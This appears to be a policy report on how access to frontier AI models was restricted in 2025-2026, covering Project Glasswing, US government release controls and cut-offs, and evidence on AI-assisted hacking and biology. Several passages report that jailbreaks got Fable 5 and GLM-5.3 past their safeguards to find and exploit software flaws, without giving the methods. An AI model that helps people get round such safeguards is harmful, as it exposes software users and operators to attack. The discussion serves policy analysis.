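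Anthropic also pays less for tokens than its customers do. Customers paid it $16.3 billion in those six months, almost seven times what their tokens cost to produce. Most of the difference isn't profit, because it has to cover expenses like training and staff. While chips are scarce, Anthropic's internal use also means giving up the money it could have earned by selling the same capacity.

The amount that people spend on AI also isn't a good measure of the power they get from it. A retailer might spend $10 million on AI to answer complaints without changing its market share. A small group of officials might spend $5,000 on AI to draft an election law that keeps their party in office for a decade. They would appear in the sales figures as one of Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers.

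## Access decisions of 2025 and 2026: withheld models, restricted releases and cut-offs

Sales figures leave out models that a company chooses not to sell or that a government stops it from selling. In 2026, both happened to some of the world's strongest models. These decisions are useful evidence of who controls access in practice, although there are only a handful and the people responsible didn't always explain their reasons.

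### Invited partners and vetted applicants

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune had revealed its existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar one.

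Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 organisations besides Anthropic itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 unnamed organisations also got access. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put this first group at "roughly 50" and announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries.

The first partners built or maintained critical software. For the expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic chose these partners itself, although it worked with the US government and the security industry before expanding the project and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such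 efforts.

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 partners. After that, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. An agent task that read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $75, compared with $30 on Fable 5.1. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted version cost $8 and $40, or $24 for the same task. The main barrier is now approval, because a small firm that could afford the public model could also afford the restricted one.

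Choosing partners by how many people depend on them makes sense for security, but it gives the strongest AI to organisations that are already powerful. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments reading the list of partners and finding only American corporations. The partners got the model for defensive work, which limits what else they could gain from it. But two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell cyber defence, so they could use a model for it that their smaller competitors couldn't rent.

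OpenAI let defenders apply for access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The programme checks applicants' identities, and approved users meet fewer refusals, according to OpenAI. The Decoder describes three levels of access: the public GPT-5.5, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised tests that imitate attacks. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could get GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was wary of too much central control over which industries took part.

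OpenAI's restricted model was only slightly more capable than its public one. OpenAI reported that the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Vetted users therefore gained mainly from the looser filters. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that any lead Anthropic had was small and had largely disappeared within about a month of its announcement.

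OpenAI later gave some members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, a newer restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that companies such as IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare will use the programme's models to protect their own customers. A small hospital that can pay one of these companies might therefore benefit from a restricted model without access to it.

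Anthropic has also moved towards granting access by application. In October 2026 it opened three tiers of cybersecurity access to qualified applicants, and life scientists can now also apply for Mythos 5.2.

### A public version with broad filters

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later, it released Fable 5 with deliberately broad filters. They block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones such as searching for security flaws, and some that are probably harmless.

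Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic limited subscribers' access to it. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that ordinary subscriptions would include the model only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity.

When a filter passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8, Anthropic notified the customer unless the filter flagged the request as suspected distillation, so customers didn't always know which model they were using. AI researchers complained that this was misleading and would hold back open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on June 11, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The change took only two days, so customers evidently have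 some influence over a provider that cares about its reputation, although Anthropic kept the filter.

### The US government steps in

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the government a role in releases like these. It instructs officials to set up the following process:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
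2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The America First Policy Institute sees the order as formalising what companies were already doing through programmes like Trusted Access for Cyber. One difference is that the government now gets access first and helps decide who gets it next.

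Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

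Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

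Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government has not published its own technical case, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found no report of an expert evaluation behind the decision.

On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, though some Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Because of negotiations between Anthropic and the government, customers around the world got a more restricted Fable 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access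 to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said that the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic.

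OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a 13-day wait and further government tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), he notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who can read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

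Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early, and delay its release. After Anthropic lost its two best products in one evening, other developers had good reason to agree to a voluntary request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Cato Institute reach similar conclusions, so the argument doesn't depend on one political outlook.

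The White House can reply that companies made the formal decisions and that its order forbids reading it as a licensing law. Just Security adds that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. But even a quick court ruling takes time, and Anthropic complied with the June order within hours. None of these accounts describes a developer refusing a request under the framework, which would be the clearest test of whether the framework is voluntary.

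Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The administration finished the framework in August but kept it and the list of trusted partners private, according to Fortune (2026). Conner points out that, without public rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to the best AI before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the detailed tests secret but publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

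The framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials can therefore delay a model that an American company sells access to, but they have no similar process for one whose weights a Chinese company releases for free.

### What companies do with unreleased models

Some models don't reach partners or customers for a long time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney cite this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report for the think tank IAPS, and worry that nobody outside the company can check what such models can do. They argue for more transparency and oversight and better protection against theft, because any new dangerous ability appears first in an internal model.

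By late 2026, internal models were producing their own research. In October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how long certain basic computations must take. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The new methods are only slightly faster in theory, so they have little immediate practical value. However, other researchers could read the proof but couldn't use the model on their own problems.

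The owner of a private model decides which problems it works on. A company may pick famous problems because solving them attracts attention, and a scientist who studies a neglected disease can use the model only if the company invites them. The owner also decides when to announce the results. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on October 18, and the company published the proof on October 26. The delay does little harm in pure mathematics, but it could matter a great deal if the result were a way to break into a bank.

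Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secure. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

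The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause would leave others to find the same weaknesses while the maintainers of the affected systems learned nothing about them. Restricting the details temporarily is easier to defend because it gives maintainers time to make repairs.

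The NSA's position is awkward because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In discussing Mythos, Leicht similarly argues that an intelligence agency aware of secret software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone fixes them. Early access could serve that purpose as well as defence.

### Customers who lost access

Providers have also cut off ordinary customers. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of the direct access to Claude held by Windsurf, a coding app that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save scarce computing power for lasting partners. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

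In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests.

The next month, Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't supply, such as China, wherever those companies operated. It argued that those countries' governments could force the companies to share data, and that the companies could use Claude for military work or to train rival models. A company in Singapore with a Chinese parent could therefore lose access even if it had followed every other rule.

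These customers could all turn to other developers' models, which limited the damage. But a cut-off can still harm an app whose users want one particular model. Anthropic also competed with both Windsurf and OpenAI when it made the decision.

### A customer with an army

Providers have much less power over a government. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic said publicly that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate people's rights. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and said suppliers should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

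Both positions have some force. Few people would want an AI company to have a veto over national defence. But existing laws may permit surveillance that was impractical when Congress passed them, because no agency had enough staff to read everything it could collect. A supplier's terms might then be one of the few remaining limits on it.

The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred defence contractors from using its models. The dispute was still before two federal courts in April. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Competition between providers protects a coding app if one supplier cuts it off, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a provider that objects.

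Some observers think the dispute explains what happened in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very worried about the jailbreak and wanted to punish Anthropic. Conner thinks the restriction may have been legitimate but sees little reason to give this administration the benefit of the doubt. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against pure retaliation, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, partly because officials never published their reasons.

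### Who decided what

Any access arrangement has to settle who may use a model, how capable a version they get, how much they can use it, and who sets the terms. The decisions differ in which of these they settled.

| Case | Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Who may use the model |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers | OpenAI | Who may use it, and how strong a version they get |
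| Fable 5's filters | Anthropic, later with the US government | How strong a version the public gets |
| Fable 5's usage credits | Anthropic | How much subscribers can use |
| Order of June 12 | Commerce Department | Who may use the models |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | Who may use it for the first 13 days |
| Cut-offs of Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned firms | Anthropic | Who may use its models |
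| Military use of Claude | In dispute | Whose terms apply |

The power to set the terms of access matters most, because whoever has it can change everything else. On the morning of June 12, Fable 5 was available to nearly anyone who could pay, but by that night no customer could use it. Broad rental access had given them a strong model at a fairly low price, but no say in whether they could keep it.

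### Does restriction buy time or entrench power?

The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies without making anyone safer for long. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If so, an open model comparable to Mythos will soon be available to everyone, including criminals. The Stimson Center wants money and attention to go instead to repairing software and helping systems survive attacks. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's main cybersecurity agency.

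Anthropic made a similar forecast in June, when it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It concluded that defenders should have the model first so they could use those months to fix the worst flaws. The disagreement is therefore less about how long a restriction can last than about what people do in the meantime. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for a model as new as Mythos, but fears that less scrupulous companies will follow the precedent.

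Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that by late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If that is correct, the restriction on Mythos gained less than three months, which may be less time than either side expected.

Partners fixed many flaws in that period, and some fixes protect people who never had access to the model. A repair to the Linux kernel, for example, reaches most of the world's servers. This is the best argument for giving a powerful model to a small group first. It is weaker for software that a company or city government writes for itself, because none of the partners will check it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June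 expansion, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

A restriction can also outlast its purpose. Anthropic's record here is fairly good, since it released a limited public version nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and later opened the full version to applicants. The government's record is harder to judge because, although its limits on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, the framework has no public test for when a restriction should end. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use frontier AI are moving out of open politics, which makes it harder for excluded groups to object.

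### A forecast of scarce access

Before the June events, Leicht predicted that access to the best AI would become scarce and selective. Developers would restrict models to prevent misuse and distillation, they wouldn't have enough chips to serve everyone, and the US government would use its control over access to advance its interests. A new model would go first to security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else might get it months later through a chatbot or an approved app, by which time the next model would be going through the same process.

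The executive order closely matches the first two stages of this forecast. The rest has been only partly right so far, since customers in supported countries can still rent Fable 5 and its successors through an API, and the delays have lasted weeks rather than many months. The June 12 order was a stronger confirmation, since a foreign company that paid its bills, followed the rules and posed no threat would still have lost access because of its nationality.

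Leicht proposes that American allies offer land, cheap energy or a power supply for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. If an American company broke this guarantee, the host country could switch off the power, and the company would lose money on the idle chips in its data centre. If the US government ordered a cut-off, technology companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

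Such a deal would probably work better against a lasting ban than a sudden, short one. If a company spent $10 billion on a data centre abroad, it might need to earn back $2 billion a year. If the host country cut the power for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, the company would lose roughly $100 million. That loss would be unlikely to sway a government that believed it was protecting national security. A year without power would cost the company $2 billion and give it much more reason to fight the ban, but the host country would spend that year without the AI or the income from the data centre. Leicht therefore also wants these countries to keep some ability to build AI themselves, in case the guarantees fail.

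## Security evidence: attackers and defenders with the same AI

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because a model that can help a bank's security team find flaws in the bank's software can also help a thief find them. If broad access lets small groups cause great harm before everyone else can protect themselves, the case for private control is stronger. Such harm would also give frightened governments a reason to take more power.

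### When more searching helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that a technology's offence-defence balance (the cost of attack relative to defence) can change direction as both sides invest more.

Their model of hacking starts with a program that has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers search hard enough to find A of them and defenders hard enough to find D. Each side finds a random selection, and defenders fix everything they find. On average, the number of flaws that attackers have to themselves is:

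A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. In the last column, the only change is that defenders fix just half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find | Left if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

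At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps attackers. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves attackers with fewer that defenders haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line that the attacker can exploit, while a large enough army can cover the whole border. But if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, more searching continues to help attackers.

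If each side finds eight of the ten flaws with the AI and only one without it, the same formula gives attackers 7.2 flaws to themselves when only they have the AI. The number falls to 1.6 if both sides have it, and to 0.2 if only defenders do. Exclusive access for defenders is therefore the safest arrangement in the model, but in practice someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add when they write new code. It also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated tools unclear. More searching may help attackers at first, but the tools might also increase the overlap between the two sides' discoveries, which would help defenders because they can fix the flaws both sides find. Renting the same AI model to everyone should increase this overlap.

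Some critics doubt that the offense-defense balance is much use for predicting war. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* argues that technologies have no built-in balance, and that their effects depend mainly on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely if they let a country attack without fearing retaliation. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued from long-run data on war deaths that the balance rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths don't measure the balance, because a country that surrenders immediately to an overwhelming attacker may lose very few people.

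### If one person could destroy a city

Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use that discovery to destroy a city.

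The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present condition, in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom's remedies include surveillance good enough to stop almost any attacker in advance, and effective global government. He recognised that a tyrant could use these powers. If AI turned out to be a black ball, protecting people from small groups could therefore concentrate power more than an AI company's private lead would.

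*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) disputes the common claim that good AI will protect people from bad AI. It argues that this could fail in many situations because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust even a well-behaved AI to protect them, and the AI may lack the resources it needs. Byrnes was writing about AI that has escaped human control, but defenders would face similar obstacles if criminals controlled the AI. For example, a hospital can't lawfully use its AI to break into a stranger's server and delete the program attacking it, but criminals would ignore such laws. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem, and considered measures as extreme as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI.

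Defenders have some large advantages. Far more people want power stations to work than want to break them, and they have more money. Defenders can also act first, since a software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Vitalik Buterin's optimism about defensive technology is based partly on advantages like these.

These advantages matter most when people can share protection. One repair to a widely used program can protect millions of computers, while a mask mainly protects its wearer. Greater wealth can't always make up for a large difference in cost. If an attack costs $100,000 and preventing it costs $1 trillion, defenders need ten million times as much money as the attacker.

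### How the risk grows with the number of users

Even if almost everyone is harmless, the number of users matters. If each of n users independently attempts a catastrophic misuse of AI with probability p each year, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that without safeguards, the chance p that any one user succeeds in an attack is one in a million, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. If screening turns away 90% of would-be attackers, monitoring catches 90% of those who get through, and society's defences defeat 90% of the remaining attempts, that chance falls to one in a billion.

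| Users | Chance of at least one attempt without safeguards | Chance of at least one success with all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 63% |

Together, the safeguards offset a thousandfold increase in users. Screening and monitoring work best for AI accessed through an API. Once the weights are public, most of the protection has to come from society's other defences.

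The assumption that attempts are independent may not hold. A terrorist group may recruit many users at once, or someone may publish a way around a model's filters that thousands of people try in the same week. If a million users make an average of one attempt a year between them, but the attempts come in groups of ten, there will be one group a decade on average. The chance of any attempt in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%, but ten simultaneous attacks could overwhelm defences that would have stopped them one at a time. Safeguards can also fail together, for example if a stolen identity gets an attacker past both screening and monitoring.

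The first 10,000 users may be vetted professionals, so opening access to everyone else could raise the average p as well as n. A small n doesn't guarantee safety either. If ten executives control a private system and each has a 1% chance a year of misusing it, the chance that at least one misuses it in a given year is almost 10%.

### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

Hacking provides the best real evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because both have used capable AI since at least early 2026. To do harm, an attacker has to know of a flaw, build an exploit (a working way to use the flaw) and run it on a computer whose owner hasn't installed a fix. AI can speed up each step by a different amount.

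People are finding many more software security flaws than in 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI.

Attackers seem to use only a small fraction of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number newly published, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. AI-found flaws therefore seem no more dangerous on average than others.

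A low share can still mean more attacks. If the ratio was still 1.4% in mid-November, as KIberblick reports, attackers had started using about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.

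These figures may understate the danger, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The flaws added to VulnCheck's list in early 2026 had been public for a median of about 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers may be getting faster. But the number exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would bring defenders closer to the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

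The most capable models may have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws. This combination is worrying because attackers need exploits, while defenders can often fix a flaw without building one. Exploits do help defenders show that a flaw is serious, but many criminals used to lack the skill to build them.

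### Reporting a flaw doesn't fix it

Project Glasswing shows how far repairs can fall behind discoveries. Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the position on November 2:

| Stage | Number |
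|---|---|
| Possible flaws that models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". Since September, Anthropic's totals had grown by almost 12,000 possible flaws but only 15 fixes. Duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670, partly because other people find the same flaw while a report waits. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends its findings without human review.

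Comparing 37,966 with 217 is too harsh, though, because experts had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the figures leave out flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The public record also lags. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, and attackers had used only two of them. By November 30, Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

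Even so, seven out of eight disclosed flaws had no confirmed fix. More fixes will surely follow, but in the earlier example, defenders had to fix more than half of the flaws they found to gain the advantage. Access to a better model won't help volunteers much if the hard part is checking and testing fixes in their spare time.

Maintainers also have less time before someone else finds the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally allow 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this overlap would help defenders, but it helps only if defenders repair the flaw before an attacker uses it. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard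 to update, including some in critical infrastructure.

Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report. They counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, more than the 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than a surge in previously unknown flaws. An AI agent found one of these flaws in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Hackers were using it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week.

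A large company's staff can install a security fix the same day, while a small clinic may have to wait for its only IT contractor. Broad access to hacking AI can therefore widen the security gap between them, even if the clinic can rent the same model.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes within days, on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build an exploit before websites could update. In the same few days, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

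By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks by then. Defenders apparently did well, although five days is too short to rule out quieter break-ins. The researchers used AI from two companies. If one owner had kept all such AI to itself, everyone else would have had to wait for that owner to examine PHP.

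### Biological evidence from trials with novices

AI could also help people misuse biology. Researchers have tested this by giving some novices AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well they did on safe tasks that require similar skills.

In early 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 improved their written answers slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. Later models helped much more with written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

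The research organisation Active Site tested whether this advantage carried over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, or about four people and five, which is too few to show a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

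The laboratory result is reassuring about what a novice could do with AI in the summer of 2025. Working with living material takes practice that written instructions can't easily replace. But the models used in the trial are well over a year old by late 2026, and the trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or an organised group. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers' own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

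### What a delay buys

Even if a dangerous ability will eventually spread, defenders can use the time before it does. Helen Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can see that the ability is coming and ends when it is widely available.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best AI and AI that can do a particular thing. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, so a government might be able to limit how many organisations have one. But the cost of matching any fixed ability falls quickly. A rule meant to keep a certain level of hacking skill from everyone would at first cover a few data centres and eventually cover people's home computers. Nuclear controls haven't had this problem to the same extent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary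 Government Intervention?* attributes their partial success to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that restrictions block beneficial uses and become less practical as more developers can build advanced AI. They want society to adapt so that an AI ability does less harm once it has spread. Toner accepts limited delays, along with better forecasts of coming abilities, as ways to gain time for this adaptation.

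The buffer for hacking after Mythos Preview lasted about five months. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it first gave to trusted partners and then released to everyone. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government evaluator also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

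GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in tests by the security firm Irregular. It completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). More than a month after the model's release, Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly linked to it. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but victims may not know which AI an attacker used, and careful attackers may take months to prepare.

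The value of a five-month buffer depends on how fast defenders can work. A software company that fixes 20% of its remaining serious flaws each month would have about a third left after five months, while a hospital that replaces 2% of its vulnerable equipment each month would still have about 90%. Toner warns that a buffer may be too short for critical infrastructure, or that several new dangers may arrive at once.

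People who get early access also gain power. They can secure their own systems, which may lead attackers to choose less protected victims, and they learn to use the AI before their competitors do. A government or criminal insider among them could use it to attack. Giving early access to people who maintain widely shared software spreads the benefit further than giving it to the largest companies.

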